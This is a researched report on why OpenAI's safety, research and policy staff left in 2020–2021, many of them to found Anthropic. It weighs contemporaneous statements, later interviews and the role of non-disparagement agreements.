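# Why OpenAI's safety leaders left in 2020–2021: what was said then and what has been said since

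## Who left OpenAI, and what had happened there by the end of 2020

On 29 December 2020, almost two years before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start something new with a handful of colleagues. More people left over the following weeks. Many of them had worked on AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) or on policy, and most were soon working at Anthropic, a new company that now competes with OpenAI to build the strongest AI models.

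People still argue about why OpenAI's safety leaders left, but any explanation has to fit the much less disputed facts of who left, when they left and what OpenAI had done in the years before. Below, "the leavers" means the OpenAI safety, research and policy staff who left between December 2020 and mid-2021. The Anthropic founders are a smaller group, and a few leavers never joined Anthropic.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2020

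Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and to make sure everyone benefited from it. Musk, one of the main early funders, left the board in February 2018.

That April OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles that Dario Amodei helped draft. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity, ahead of any investor. Two of the commitments matter for the departures. Under the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be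 "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details worked out case by case. This promise still stood in 2020, but Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer principles no longer include it.

The second commitment was to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. OpenAI held that this was necessary because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough on its own. So anyone who did safety research at OpenAI after 2018 was working for an organization that planned to build some of the most powerful AI systems.

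That plan was expensive, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. It capped their returns, at 100 times their stake for the earliest investors, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published some years later, explained the cap as a guard against the company's own incentives, because a firm chasing unlimited returns might release something catastrophically dangerous. Altman became chief executive in spring 2019. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in exchange for rights, an agreement this report calls the Microsoft deal.

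OpenAI's researchers were also making language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text and pick up a surprising range of other skills in the process. In February 2019 they announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and at first held back the full version for fear of misuse. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and several colleagues published measurements that supported building much larger models. They trained many models of different sizes and tracked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With enough data and computing power, the loss of a model with N parameters was proportional to N^(−0.076), so each doubling in size cut it by about 5 percent. Loss fell in a similar way with more data and with more computing power.

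The curve was smooth over a huge range, so a laboratory could estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it. Improving models by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power is called scaling, and OpenAI took it further than anyone had before. GPT-3, which it introduced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

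Soon afterwards, OpenAI released what it described in its end-of-year notice as its first commercial product (OpenAI, 2020). This was an interface that let other firms' software send text to GPT-3 and get text back, without giving those firms the model itself. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Customers could still use the interface, but only Microsoft got access to the underlying model outside OpenAI.

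Dario Amodei's colleagues heard that he was leaving at a staff meeting in December 2020, and the public heard on the 29th. Anthropic dates its founding to January 2021. It became publicly known on 28 May 2021, when it announced $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Anthropic, 2021). Dario Amodei was chief executive and his sister Daniela was president.

### The leavers

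| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 (announced) | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Turn of the year | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) | Turn of the year | Anthropic, co-founder |
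| Tom Brown | Lead engineer on GPT-3 | Turn of the year | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Sam McCandlish | Research lead; scaling | Turn of the year | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Jared Kaplan | Scaling, alongside a physics post at Johns Hopkins University | By January 2021 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Benjamin Mann | Technical staff; GPT-3 | Turn of the year | Anthropic, from its founding |
| Tom Henighan | Technical staff; GPT-3 | Turn of the year | Anthropic |
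| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | January 2021 | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Research scientist | February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the language model alignment team | Early 2021 | Alignment Research Center |

The departure dates are less certain than they look in a table. OpenAI gave a date only for Dario Amodei. Several of the others come from commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion of the announcement, who pieced them together from Twitter posts, LinkedIn profiles and second-hand reports. These dates are consistent with a June 2021 report in the trade publication AI Business that most of the group had left in December or January. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) describes Dario Amodei and six colleagues celebrating their last day on a video call, so a core group may well have left together. The rest left over a couple of months.

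Christiano is the clearest example of someone who left OpenAI in early 2021 but did not help found Anthropic. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually intend, from 2017 to 2021. His team worked on language models in particular (METR, *Paul Christiano*). In April 2021, he announced that he was now working full-time on a new nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, *Announcing the alignment research center*, 2021). In September 2026, he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). Leaving OpenAI in early 2021 is therefore weak evidence that a person shared the Anthropic founders' reasons.

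### Seven, eleven or fifteen

Published counts of the group run from seven to about fifteen, mostly because people are counting different things.

Anthropic has seven co-founders in the legal sense. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, refers to the two Amodeis and "our five other co-founders". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists those five as Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah.

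Mann's status as a founder is ambiguous, so writing "eight founders" isn't exactly a mistake. According to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), he is described in a footnote to the filing as having been there since the founding and as often being called a co-founder. But he doesn't belong to the entity through which the seven will hold 50.1 percent of shareholders' votes, and the filing's other references to co-founders leave him out. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened an office in Singapore. A spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a cofounder.

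The figure of eleven comes from AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), and it counts former OpenAI staff at the new company, founders or not. The eleven include Askell, Henighan and Joseph, plus two more people, Kamal Ndousse and Catherine Olsson, and they leave out Olah and Kaplan. (Of the employees whom Anthropic listed publicly at that point, exactly one, Andrew Jones, had never worked at OpenAI.)

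Including Olah and Kaplan raises the count from eleven to thirteen. Adding Christiano makes it fourteen, and adding Jacob Jackson, who according to the forum commenters left at about the same time for an unrelated project of his own, makes it fifteen. Journalists who have written "nearly a dozen" or "about fifteen" may have counted differently, but both numbers can be correct, depending on who is included.

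### "Safety leaders" who built GPT-3

The common description of the leavers as OpenAI's safety people is about half right. Daniela Amodei had safety in her title, and Christiano ran an alignment team. Clark worked on policy, and Dario Amodei was in charge of research in general. According to OpenAI, he set the research direction jointly with co-founder Ilya Sutskever and worked with the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors were leavers. Brown and Mann were listed first and second, Dario Amodei was last (the place that usually goes to the senior researcher), and Kaplan, Askell, Henighan, Clark and McCandlish were in between.

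Commenters in another forum thread, *Anthropic’s founding team consists of, specifically, people who formerly led safety*, disagreed about whether to call Amodei OpenAI's "head of safety". One thought the description was fair because he had led safety efforts there. Another replied that nobody who read it would guess that he had also spent two years leading the company's main capabilities work. Both appear to have had their facts right, but the second has the better case because the label omits such a large part of his work.

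The list of past work that Anthropic published at its launch is just as mixed. It includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 catalogue of ways learning systems go wrong, and the 2017 research on learning from human preferences, in which people compare pairs of a system's behaviours and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer. It also includes GPT-3 and the scaling laws. Often the same people did both kinds of work. Brown helped write the paper on human preferences before he became the lead engineer on GPT-3, and Amodei was an author of all four. The two kinds of work were also linked in practice, because the researchers needed a language model good enough to hold a conversation before they could try human feedback on anything richer than a video game.

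"Safety leader" should therefore mean someone with senior responsibility for safety, alignment or policy, not someone who objected to large models. Some of OpenAI's most important builders were among those who left, so it is hard to describe the departures as cautious people fleeing the builders.

### Four explanations and three kinds of evidence

Participants and journalists have offered four main explanations.

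- The leavers had their own idea of how scaling and safety research should go together, and wanted a company where they could act on it.
- The Microsoft deal and the turn towards selling products had taken OpenAI somewhere they did not want to go.
- They, or at any rate the most senior of them, had stopped trusting Sam Altman.
- They were on one side of a struggle inside OpenAI over power and credit, and leaving was how it ended.

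All four could be partly true, or true of different people. They differ mainly in the quality of the evidence, which depends a lot on when a statement was made.

Public statements and news reports from 2020 and 2021 include OpenAI's December notice and a Financial Times article of 28 May 2021, which the web page *Anthropic AI* quotes. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the split, who attributed it to differences over direction after Microsoft's investment. Nobody speaking then knew that ChatGPT would come or that Anthropic would become valuable, so hindsight can't have influenced what they said. But they could have been tactful because the two sides still expected to work together, or have wanted to keep investors and staff calm.

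Contemporaneous private records are notes, emails and memos that people wrote before or during the departures and that became public only years later. They are the best guide to what someone thought in 2020, but each gives one person's side, sometimes written during a quarrel, and whoever released them chose what to release.

Every account from 2022 onwards is retrospective, whether it comes directly from a participant or from a journalist relying on participants' memories. NDTV, for example, reported Dario Amodei's later explanation that he left over differences in vision and approach. Most of the detail about motives comes from these retrospective accounts. They are also the most open to hindsight bias, the tendency to remember having foreseen what happened, and the participants now have a great deal at stake. By Lichtenberg's count, each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million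 of its shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the stock-market listing price of $83 a share that Singh gives. Altman, whose conduct is part of the dispute, runs the company they compete with.

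## What OpenAI and the leavers said in 2020 and 2021

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in a short post, "Organizational update from OpenAI", published between Christmas and New Year. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a reason in it. The leavers said little more over the next few months, and their statements don't give a single explanation.

### OpenAI's December notice

The notice is written in the company's own "we" and quotes Altman, Amodei and Mira Murati, an executive who was taking on a bigger role. OpenAI chose all the quotations. Amodei's come from the staff meeting earlier that month, where he thanked Altman and everyone else, said he was proud of their work, and predicted that OpenAI would do great things. He added that they all shared the goal of safe AGI, "so it's incumbent on all of us in this space to work together". These remarks, typical of a farewell to colleagues, are decent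 evidence that he wanted to leave on good terms, but they are no evidence that he agreed with how OpenAI was being run, since people can share a goal and disagree completely about how to reach it.

Altman was just as warm. He thanked Amodei for four and a half years of contributions, wished "him and his co-founders" well, and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". OpenAI called the new venture a "project" elsewhere in the notice, but projects don't usually have co-founders, so Altman evidently knew before the new year that Amodei was starting an organization.

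OpenAI came close to giving a reason when it wrote that the new project, going by what the leavers "tell us", would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". This is a hedged, second-hand description of a plan, and it contains no complaint. But OpenAI could have described how the new venture would differ from it in many ways, and it chose the balance between research and products. That choice may hint at why they left. OpenAI had also started selling access to GPT-3 that year, so it may have wanted customers to know that the people who built GPT-3 weren't about to start a competing business, or both explanations may be right.

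In the same notice, OpenAI made Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, citing her leadership in getting the GPT-3 interface to customers. It said its changes would "put greater focus on the integration of research, product, and safety". Murati said that by carefully putting its models into products people already used, OpenAI would gain experience with deploying them safely. On this view, commercial work is partly safety work. She also promised that OpenAI would keep publishing research on AI's impact "independent of our immediate product goals". OpenAI was thus tying research more closely to products on the same day it announced that a group was leaving to do less product work. The notice doesn't show whether either of these caused the other. The reorganization could have been one of the things the leavers disliked, or OpenAI could have reorganized because its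 head of research was leaving.

OpenAI's announcement named only Dario Amodei among those leaving and gave no number beyond "a handful". It didn't mention that Daniela Amodei, the vice president of safety and policy, was leaving too, although Altman said in it that OpenAI's focus on research, and on safety especially, had "never been stronger". It also didn't mention Microsoft or any disagreement.

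Little can be inferred from these gaps, because companies almost never announce that a senior person left after an argument. OpenAI would probably have published much the same text whether the parting was friendly or bitter.

### Clark's notice and the guesses on LessWrong

Jack Clark was the next to announce his departure, in the 4 January issue of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 230* (Clark, 2021). He wrote that he had left "to work on something new with some colleagues" and that it would be a while before he had much to say about it. In the meantime he would keep working on AI policy and on ways of assessing AI systems, and would soon announce that year's AI Index, a report on AI progress that he co-chaired at Stanford University. He gave no other reason for leaving and didn't criticize anyone. Clark and Chris Olah also announced their departures on Twitter.

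That left room for guesswork, much of it on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long worried about the dangers of advanced AI. The person who posted OpenAI's notice there, in the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, asked whether anyone knew what the new project was, and nobody did. One reader wrote that the loss of Dario Amodei, Clark and Olah suggested that OpenAI had a worse effect on AI risk than the reader had thought, and that the biggest remaining uncertainty was what would happen to Paul Christiano and his team. Early in 2021, Christiano announced that he had left too. Another reader wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI, and someone replied that Jan Leike, who had recently joined, would lead its alignment team.

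These readers were guessing why people had left from a list of names alone. A dispute about safety is a natural guess when several people known for caring about safety leave a laboratory together, but the same list would also fit a dispute about products, a dispute about the boss, or a few friends with a good idea for a company.

Better-connected observers weren't much better informed. The blogger Scott Alexander covered the departures in a 2021 round-up of links, preserved in an archive of his blog on a page titled *Chris Olah*. He wrote that "most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers" had left "en masse for poorly-understood reasons", and listed Amodei, Olah, Clark and Christiano. The reasons were indeed poorly understood, but the rest of his description was less accurate, because Clark worked on policy, Amodei had been running research in general, and OpenAI still had an alignment team.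 Alexander also reported that Amodei was now working with a nonprofit called the Cooperative AI Foundation, and didn't mention Anthropic, which by its own account had existed since January.

### Christiano's answer

Of the public answers the leavers gave soon after the departures, Christiano's was the most direct. In *AMA* ("ask me anything"), he took questions on LessWrong from 30 April to 1 May 2021, and one reader asked whether there was a particular reason so many people had left OpenAI at around the same time.

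Christiano was "pretty hesitant" to speak for the others. He wrote that he left largely because he wanted to work on "more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment". He had generally expected to return to that kind of work eventually, and OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure hadn't put him in charge of the alignment team.

He also said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence", although several coincidences had played a part. Many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had left, so he gained less by staying and more by talking to people outside. The departures had also shaken up safety work at the company, and it felt to him like an unusually good moment for his team to change managers. He added that this last reason might be a rationalization.

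Christiano's answer shows why a dozen or so departures don't amount to a dozen separate judgments on OpenAI. Once some people leave, the place becomes less attractive to colleagues who liked working with them, and those colleagues may leave too without sharing the original complaint or even knowing exactly what it was.

His view of OpenAI was fairly positive too. Christiano thought AI companies needed strong teams that practise alignment on the most advanced models available, because even if alignment wasn't extremely hard, there was a reasonable chance that people would fail by doing a poor job at the critical time. He had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to get such an effort going. It still existed under Leike, and similar efforts had started elsewhere in the company. He told readers who wanted to do this work that OpenAI still seemed a good place to go, though he warned that he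 was less informed than he had been a few months before. This was a surprisingly reassuring answer for the LessWrong reader who was waiting to see what happened to Christiano's team. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which suggests that his goodwill was real.

### Two accounts on 28 May 2021

Anthropic's announcement of its $124 million in funding on 28 May 2021 doesn't mention OpenAI. It credits the team with seven pieces of earlier research, including GPT-3, which they had built at OpenAI. A newcomer to the field could have thought that GPT-3 was the work of an independent group.

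The announcement quotes only Dario Amodei, who said that Anthropic wanted to make the research advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy those systems in a way that benefits people. Anthropic expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term".

That last phrase matches what OpenAI had written in December about research and products, so the two companies' public statements agree on this one point. But Amodei's "in the immediate term" allows for products later, and with "then deploy" he comes close to promising them. He also listed greater capability first among the things he wanted from the new systems. Their company's first public statement is therefore evidence against the idea that the leavers objected to OpenAI building powerful models, or to anyone ever selling them.

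The document is mainly a funding announcement, though, and people rarely use those to describe a quarrel with their last employer. It names the investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and invites researchers, engineers and operations staff to apply for jobs.

The Financial Times gave a different account on the same day. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), as quoted on the web page *Anthropic AI*, cited two people familiar with the split in reporting that the schism "followed differences over the group's direction" after OpenAI took Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019.

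So a specific reason was in print one day short of five months after OpenAI's notice. Anthropic's founders can't have made this one up later, once the company had a reputation to protect, as people discussing its origins often suspect. The date doesn't settle whether they made up other explanations later.

Still, people often read too much into the sentence. "People familiar with the split" could be leavers, people who stayed at OpenAI, or investors who had heard about it from one side. "Followed" gives the order of events and only suggests a cause. "Direction" could mean selling products, publishing less, the pace of research, or who got to decide these things. Microsoft invested in July 2019, and Amodei stayed for another seventeen months, which is a long time if he found the investment itself intolerable. The disagreement more plausibly came from what OpenAI did after taking the money,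 which is also the more natural reading of the sentence.

People use the word "direction" when they have a real disagreement about it, but also when they would rather not discuss a personal conflict, so the word alone can't show whether there was also a personal conflict.

Other versions of the newspaper's story add little evidence. An online bibliography lists the article by Waters and Kruppa with an abstract that mentions tensions between research and commercial interests. That may be a fair summary, but a machine wrote it, so it is poor evidence of what the two people said. Five days after the article, AI Business called OpenAI "something of a Microsoft vassal", but that was the publication's own opinion. It quoted no leaver on why they had left, so it doesn't independently support the Microsoft explanation.

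AI Business quoted an Anthropic job advertisement in which the company described itself as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". The company said it valued this over work on "smaller and more specific puzzles", whereas Christiano had left OpenAI to do nearly the opposite.

### Olah's case for Anthropic

The longest statement by a leaver in 2021 is Olah's, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a podcast interview from shortly after Anthropic's launch. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to work on large social problems. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked what Anthropic's vision was for contributing to AI safety, and Olah answered that question rather than the slightly different one of why he had left OpenAI.

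His main argument had two premises. The first was that people would build larger and larger models almost whatever happened. The second was that large models differ in kind from small ones, so some safety problems can only be studied in large ones. His example was that the largest language models would sometimes give a wrong answer when they demonstrably had the right one. Nobody could study this in small models because they struggled to produce a coherent sentence.

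If both premises hold, a safety researcher without access to the largest models is always working on outdated problems. Olah estimated the delay at one to three years, with university laboratories that had a few processors facing the longest delays. Even inside a company that trained large models, he thought, safety researchers who weren't closely tied to the scaling effort would be about a year behind, or six months at best. The models need specialized infrastructure and are expensive to run, and often only the people who trained them know how to work with them. Anthropic's solution was to put scaling, interpretability, research on human feedback and work on social effects into one team.

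Olah hoped that scaling research would help safety in another way. Researchers could already use smooth curves to predict how well a larger model would predict text. He suggested that similar curves might exist for safety, an idea he credited to Jared Kaplan. They would show how well a model does what people want, depending on its size and the amount of human feedback it has had. Researchers could then reason about the safety of models not yet built. He called the idea "extremely speculative".

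Wiblin raised the objection that a safety company training large models might speed up the thing it was worried about. Olah said he had a lot of sympathy for the concern. He worried most about a race in which companies cut corners, and he thought Anthropic could avoid contributing to one by being careful about which models it trained and how it publicized them. He also argued that people who thought large models were too dangerous to build should want a dramatic slowdown, perhaps a ban on models above a certain size. Governments and companies would never agree to that without compelling evidence, which only people who worked on large models could produce.

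Finally, Olah gave an example with numbers he made up on the spot. In it, one laboratory devotes 5 percent of its effort to safety and Anthropic devotes 50 or 70 percent, which is ten to fourteen times the share. If safety research is also twenty times as effective when done on large models, access to those models matters even more than the difference in share. Olah doubted that safety and capabilities could be separated this way, but the example suggests he thought most of the value came from doing safety research on large models.

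Olah made a good case for doing safety research inside an organization that builds the largest models, but OpenAI was such an organization, so this doesn't fully explain why he left. He even used his work there as an example. He and his colleagues had found "multimodal neurons", parts of an image model that respond to a photograph of a thing, a drawing of it and its written name, and he said they couldn't have done this without state-of-the-art models and close integration with the people building them. He came closest to explaining his departure when he said that bringing all these kinds of work together in a tightly integrated team was "pretty unusual", and when he described the delay at companies that keep their safety researchers at a distance from scaling. He had worked at two large AI laboratories, Google's and OpenAI's, and he didn't say whether he meant either of them.

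Olah's views are also hard to combine with Christiano's. Olah thought that theorizing about AI safety "a priori can really easily lead you astray" and wanted to study real systems, while Christiano left so that he could do more theory. Each had led a team at OpenAI, and they left within a few months of each other. Only a very broad complaint about OpenAI's research could explain both departures, and neither of them made one in public. Claims about what the leavers thought should therefore probably specify which leavers they mean.

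### Why they said so little

Anthropic was still being set up in January 2021, which explains much of the leavers' early silence. It registered in California on 3 February, according to AI Business, and didn't announce itself until late May. Clark promised to say more later, apparently because his new employer hadn't launched yet. The timing explains why the leavers said little about their plans, but not why they stayed quiet about OpenAI after Anthropic launched.

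Both sides also hoped to keep working together. This explanation has the best evidence from the time. Altman and Amodei each said so in December, and the article on multimodal neurons, research that Olah had done at OpenAI, came out in March 2021, three months after he left. Amodei had also helped write the Charter, and a public feud would have been a bad start for anyone who took its merge-and-assist clause seriously.

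Anthropic's need for money and staff gave its founders reasons both to avoid a public dispute with OpenAI and to say they had left over safety, if that was true. At the time of the interview with 80,000 Hours, the company had 17 people and no office, was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster, and badly wanted engineers and a security specialist. A fight with one of the best-known laboratories in the field could have put off investors and recruits. But Jaan Tallinn, who led the investment, cared a lot about AI safety by Olah's account, and he and some of the engineers might have responded very well to a story of principled people leaving over safety. The founders didn't tell that story in public, though they may have told it in private.

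The leavers' restraint was probably also partly courtesy, since most people don't criticize a former employer in public. Christiano explained only his own departure, which looks like good manners.

Another suggestion is that lawyers handled the exits and left everyone wary of saying anything. This is fairly likely when senior people leave to start a company in the same field, but nothing OpenAI or Anthropic published in 2020 or 2021 mentions legal talks, so the suggestion is based on how such departures usually happen.

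### Whether they had promised not to criticize OpenAI

One possible cause of the silence became public only in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. It forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all the equity in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

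*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post written in response, dated OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements to 2017 at the latest and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. In the wording it quoted, signers promised not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" and accepted liability for all damages if they did. One commenter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 when it was still purely a nonprofit, had signed with no equity at stake. The people who left in 2020 and 2021 did so after OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm, so if they were given the standard paperwork, it probably came with a threat to their equity.

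We don't know whether the Anthropic founders signed non-disparagement agreements like these. The best evidence comes from how OpenAI backed down. According to *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), an overview of the affair, Altman at first partly acknowledged the problem and promised a fix, but offered former staff no relief beyond an invitation to contact him privately. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from their promises not to disparage it, unless it had made the same promise to them. *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) reports that Bloomberg confirmed the release from one-sided agreements, though a reader who replied to it suspected that many prominent safety people hadn't received the release email.

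Piper, commenting under the LessWrong post, wrote that the exception for mutual agreements covered Ilya Sutskever and "likely also Anthropic leadership". A former employee in the same discussion, apparently the researcher Jacob Hilton, had a "strong guess" that it referred only to the original Anthropic departures and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Both knew the subject well, and Hilton had been under one of the agreements himself. But neither claimed to have seen an agreement with any Anthropic founder, and one may have influenced the other, since they were writing in the same thread.

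There is even less evidence about the rest of the leavers. The post listed Clark and Christiano among people in important AI policy or safety jobs who might have signed the agreements. Piper guessed that everyone on that list except Clark and one person who had left in 2018 had since been released, if they had ever been bound. She pointed out that OpenAI hadn't offered Geoffrey Irving an agreement, so it evidently didn't ask everyone to sign.

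Even if the leavers signed an agreement, it might explain less of their silence than one would expect. One signer in the thread, evidently Beth Barnes of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote that she could not recall the financial penalties ever affecting her decisions, and that she had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed. In her experience, researchers had stronger reasons to keep quiet. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already ruled out criticism based on what they had seen inside a company, companies could informally make life harder for critics, and researchers generally wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Confidentiality and the risk of informal retaliation would have discouraged the leavers from speaking whether or not they signed anything else. But Barnes hadn't left to found a competitor, and people who had might reasonably have been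 more nervous about a lawsuit.

A mutual agreement would fit the friendly tone of December 2020, because it would have restrained Altman as well as Amodei. But if there was one, nobody has said when the two sides made it, and Altman may simply have meant what he said.

More importantly, a promise not to disparage OpenAI would affect which reasons people could safely give for leaving. Someone who had made that promise could more freely say that they wanted to build a company around their own research ideas than that they thought OpenAI's chief executive was dishonest. If the founders did sign, their public statements would lean towards the first kind of reason even if the second had mattered just as much to them. The reasons they gave could still be true, but the lack of any complaint about Altman in 2021 would be very weak evidence that they had none.

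## The founders' explanation: a separate vision for research and safety

From 2022 onwards, the Anthropic founders gave an inoffensive explanation for their departure in a series of interviews. They had a particular idea of how to do AI research, they trusted one another, and they wanted an organization in which everyone worked on that idea. They have kept to this explanation for more than four years, though Dario Amodei's remarks about OpenAI have become much sharper.

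### A "focused research bet"

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), Lucas Perry asked both Amodeis why they had founded the company a little over a year earlier. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Daniela Amodei said they had wanted "to make a focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed closely about research and safety. Dario Amodei described the bet as "scaling plus safety". He said the seven founders were already making it inside OpenAI but came to think it would be better to have an organization that focused on it "top to bottom" and "could make all its strategic decisions with this bet in mind".

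In practice this was the plan Chris Olah had described in 2021, with one team doing both scaling and safety research. Daniela Amodei pictured capabilities work as a central pillar, with safety research wrapping around it like a helix.

Dario Amodei compared large models to an office or a computing cluster, which an organization needs whatever it is trying to achieve. In his view, a new model is blank and "probably unaligned", and what matters is what people do with it next. The comparison makes models sound safer than they are because, unlike bigger offices, bigger models are more dangerous and competitors rush to match them. But it helps explain how the founders could build GPT-3 and think of themselves as safety researchers without feeling much contradiction.

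He also gave a reason why the two halves of the bet belonged together. Particular skills can appear quite suddenly, even though the loss falls smoothly as models grow. For example, when asked to add two three-digit numbers, a model with five billion parameters was always wrong, while one with a hundred billion was right 70 or 80 percent of the time. People who worry about advanced AI often worry that something will change fast as systems approach human level, and this was a small example of such a change that researchers could study. Amodei's example strengthens Olah's argument that some safety problems exist only in large models, because it suggests that researchers can't always tell from the smooth fall in loss when a new ability or problem will arrive, and may have to build the model to find out.

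When Perry asked whether AI's danger to humanity's survival was part of their thinking, Dario Amodei said it was part of the motivation. But he called the case for that danger "an argument with many steps" that seemed "at least potentially legitimate", and he wasn't sure there was much value in talking about it a lot. He preferred to work on concrete problems in existing models that might teach researchers something about future ones. His answer is much milder than the popular picture of people fleeing OpenAI in alarm. He probably wasn't toning it down for the podcast's listeners, who were about as receptive to alarm as any audience he could have found.

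### Why leave instead of arguing

A shared research plan doesn't by itself explain why anyone would leave a senior job at a laboratory that already had the largest models. Dario Amodei answered this most fully in a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision", and that someone who thinks an organization is handling AI badly should find some people they trust, leave, and show that another way works.

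Amodei argues that leaving gives someone more influence than staying. An employee who disagrees with the boss can only keep arguing, while a competitor can attract the staff and customers the boss wants. If the new company has better practices and still keeps up technically, he expects other companies to copy them, partly out of admiration and partly because nobody wants to look irresponsible. He calls this a "race to the top", and his main example is interpretability. Anthropic funded an interpretability team for three or four years without any commercial use for the results. When the work attracted recruits, he told them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down, and those companies soon had interpretability teams too. Anthropic lost an advantage over its competitors, but Amodei counted that as a success because he thinks it doesn't matter who wins as long as good practices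 spread.

If this is right, the founders traded influence over OpenAI for some influence over all AI companies. That trade looks better the less influence they had left at OpenAI. As vice president of research, Amodei formally had plenty, and Paul Christiano thought the departures had disrupted OpenAI's safety work. The argument best explains why someone who was already losing the important disputes would leave, but it doesn't explain what those disputes were about.

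Amodei told Fridman that it was more productive to "do a clean experiment" than to argue, and in 2025 he spoke of a "side-by-side experiment" between the two companies. The experiment isn't very clean, because OpenAI lost many of its senior safety and research people to Anthropic, which changed both companies. They have also competed ever since, and the race to the top only works if they affect each other's behaviour. We therefore can't learn from OpenAI's record after 2021 what it would have become if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

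The hope of influencing competitors may also be a later addition. When Perry asked the Amodeis in 2022 why they had started Anthropic, neither mentioned that hope.

### How the wording changed

Dario Amodei explained the departure in July 2023, as reported in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI believed strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they would also need alignment or safety work because computing power alone doesn't give a model its values. By his account, the group held these beliefs "even more so than most people there", trusted one another, and left to start a company.

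This time he compared the founders with their colleagues, which he had barely done in 2022, but he still made no complaint. The magazine's editors nevertheless introduced the interview as about his "concerns with OpenAI" and wrote that he had quit to build "a more trusted model". He had actually said that the people trusted each other, which is a different reason for leaving.

In the Fridman interview, Amodei no longer presented scaling as what set the founders apart, and said OpenAI had been "getting on board" with it. He said safety had in a way always been part of OpenAI's "messaging", but he had wanted a cautious, straightforward and honest way of developing powerful AI, in which safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He denied that the founders had left over the Microsoft deal or commercialization. He also said, without naming anyone, that a person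 in this position might think the other side dishonest, and might or might not be right.

He was blunter in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said OpenAI's leaders supported scaling, even though many people inside and outside the company didn't. But once Anthropic's founders realized how important the technology would be, they felt they had to build it in the right way, and they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He said there were a number of reasons for this, which he wouldn't go into. He also said the scaling results had made the founders realize for the first time that AI would probably have serious consequences for national security. National security hadn't come up when he explained the founding to Perry or to Fortune, and he was now talking to a foreign-policy audience, though he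 may well have thought so in 2020. In a 2026 filmed interview that Cockatoo transcribed, he cited a lack of trust as well as the lack of a shared vision.

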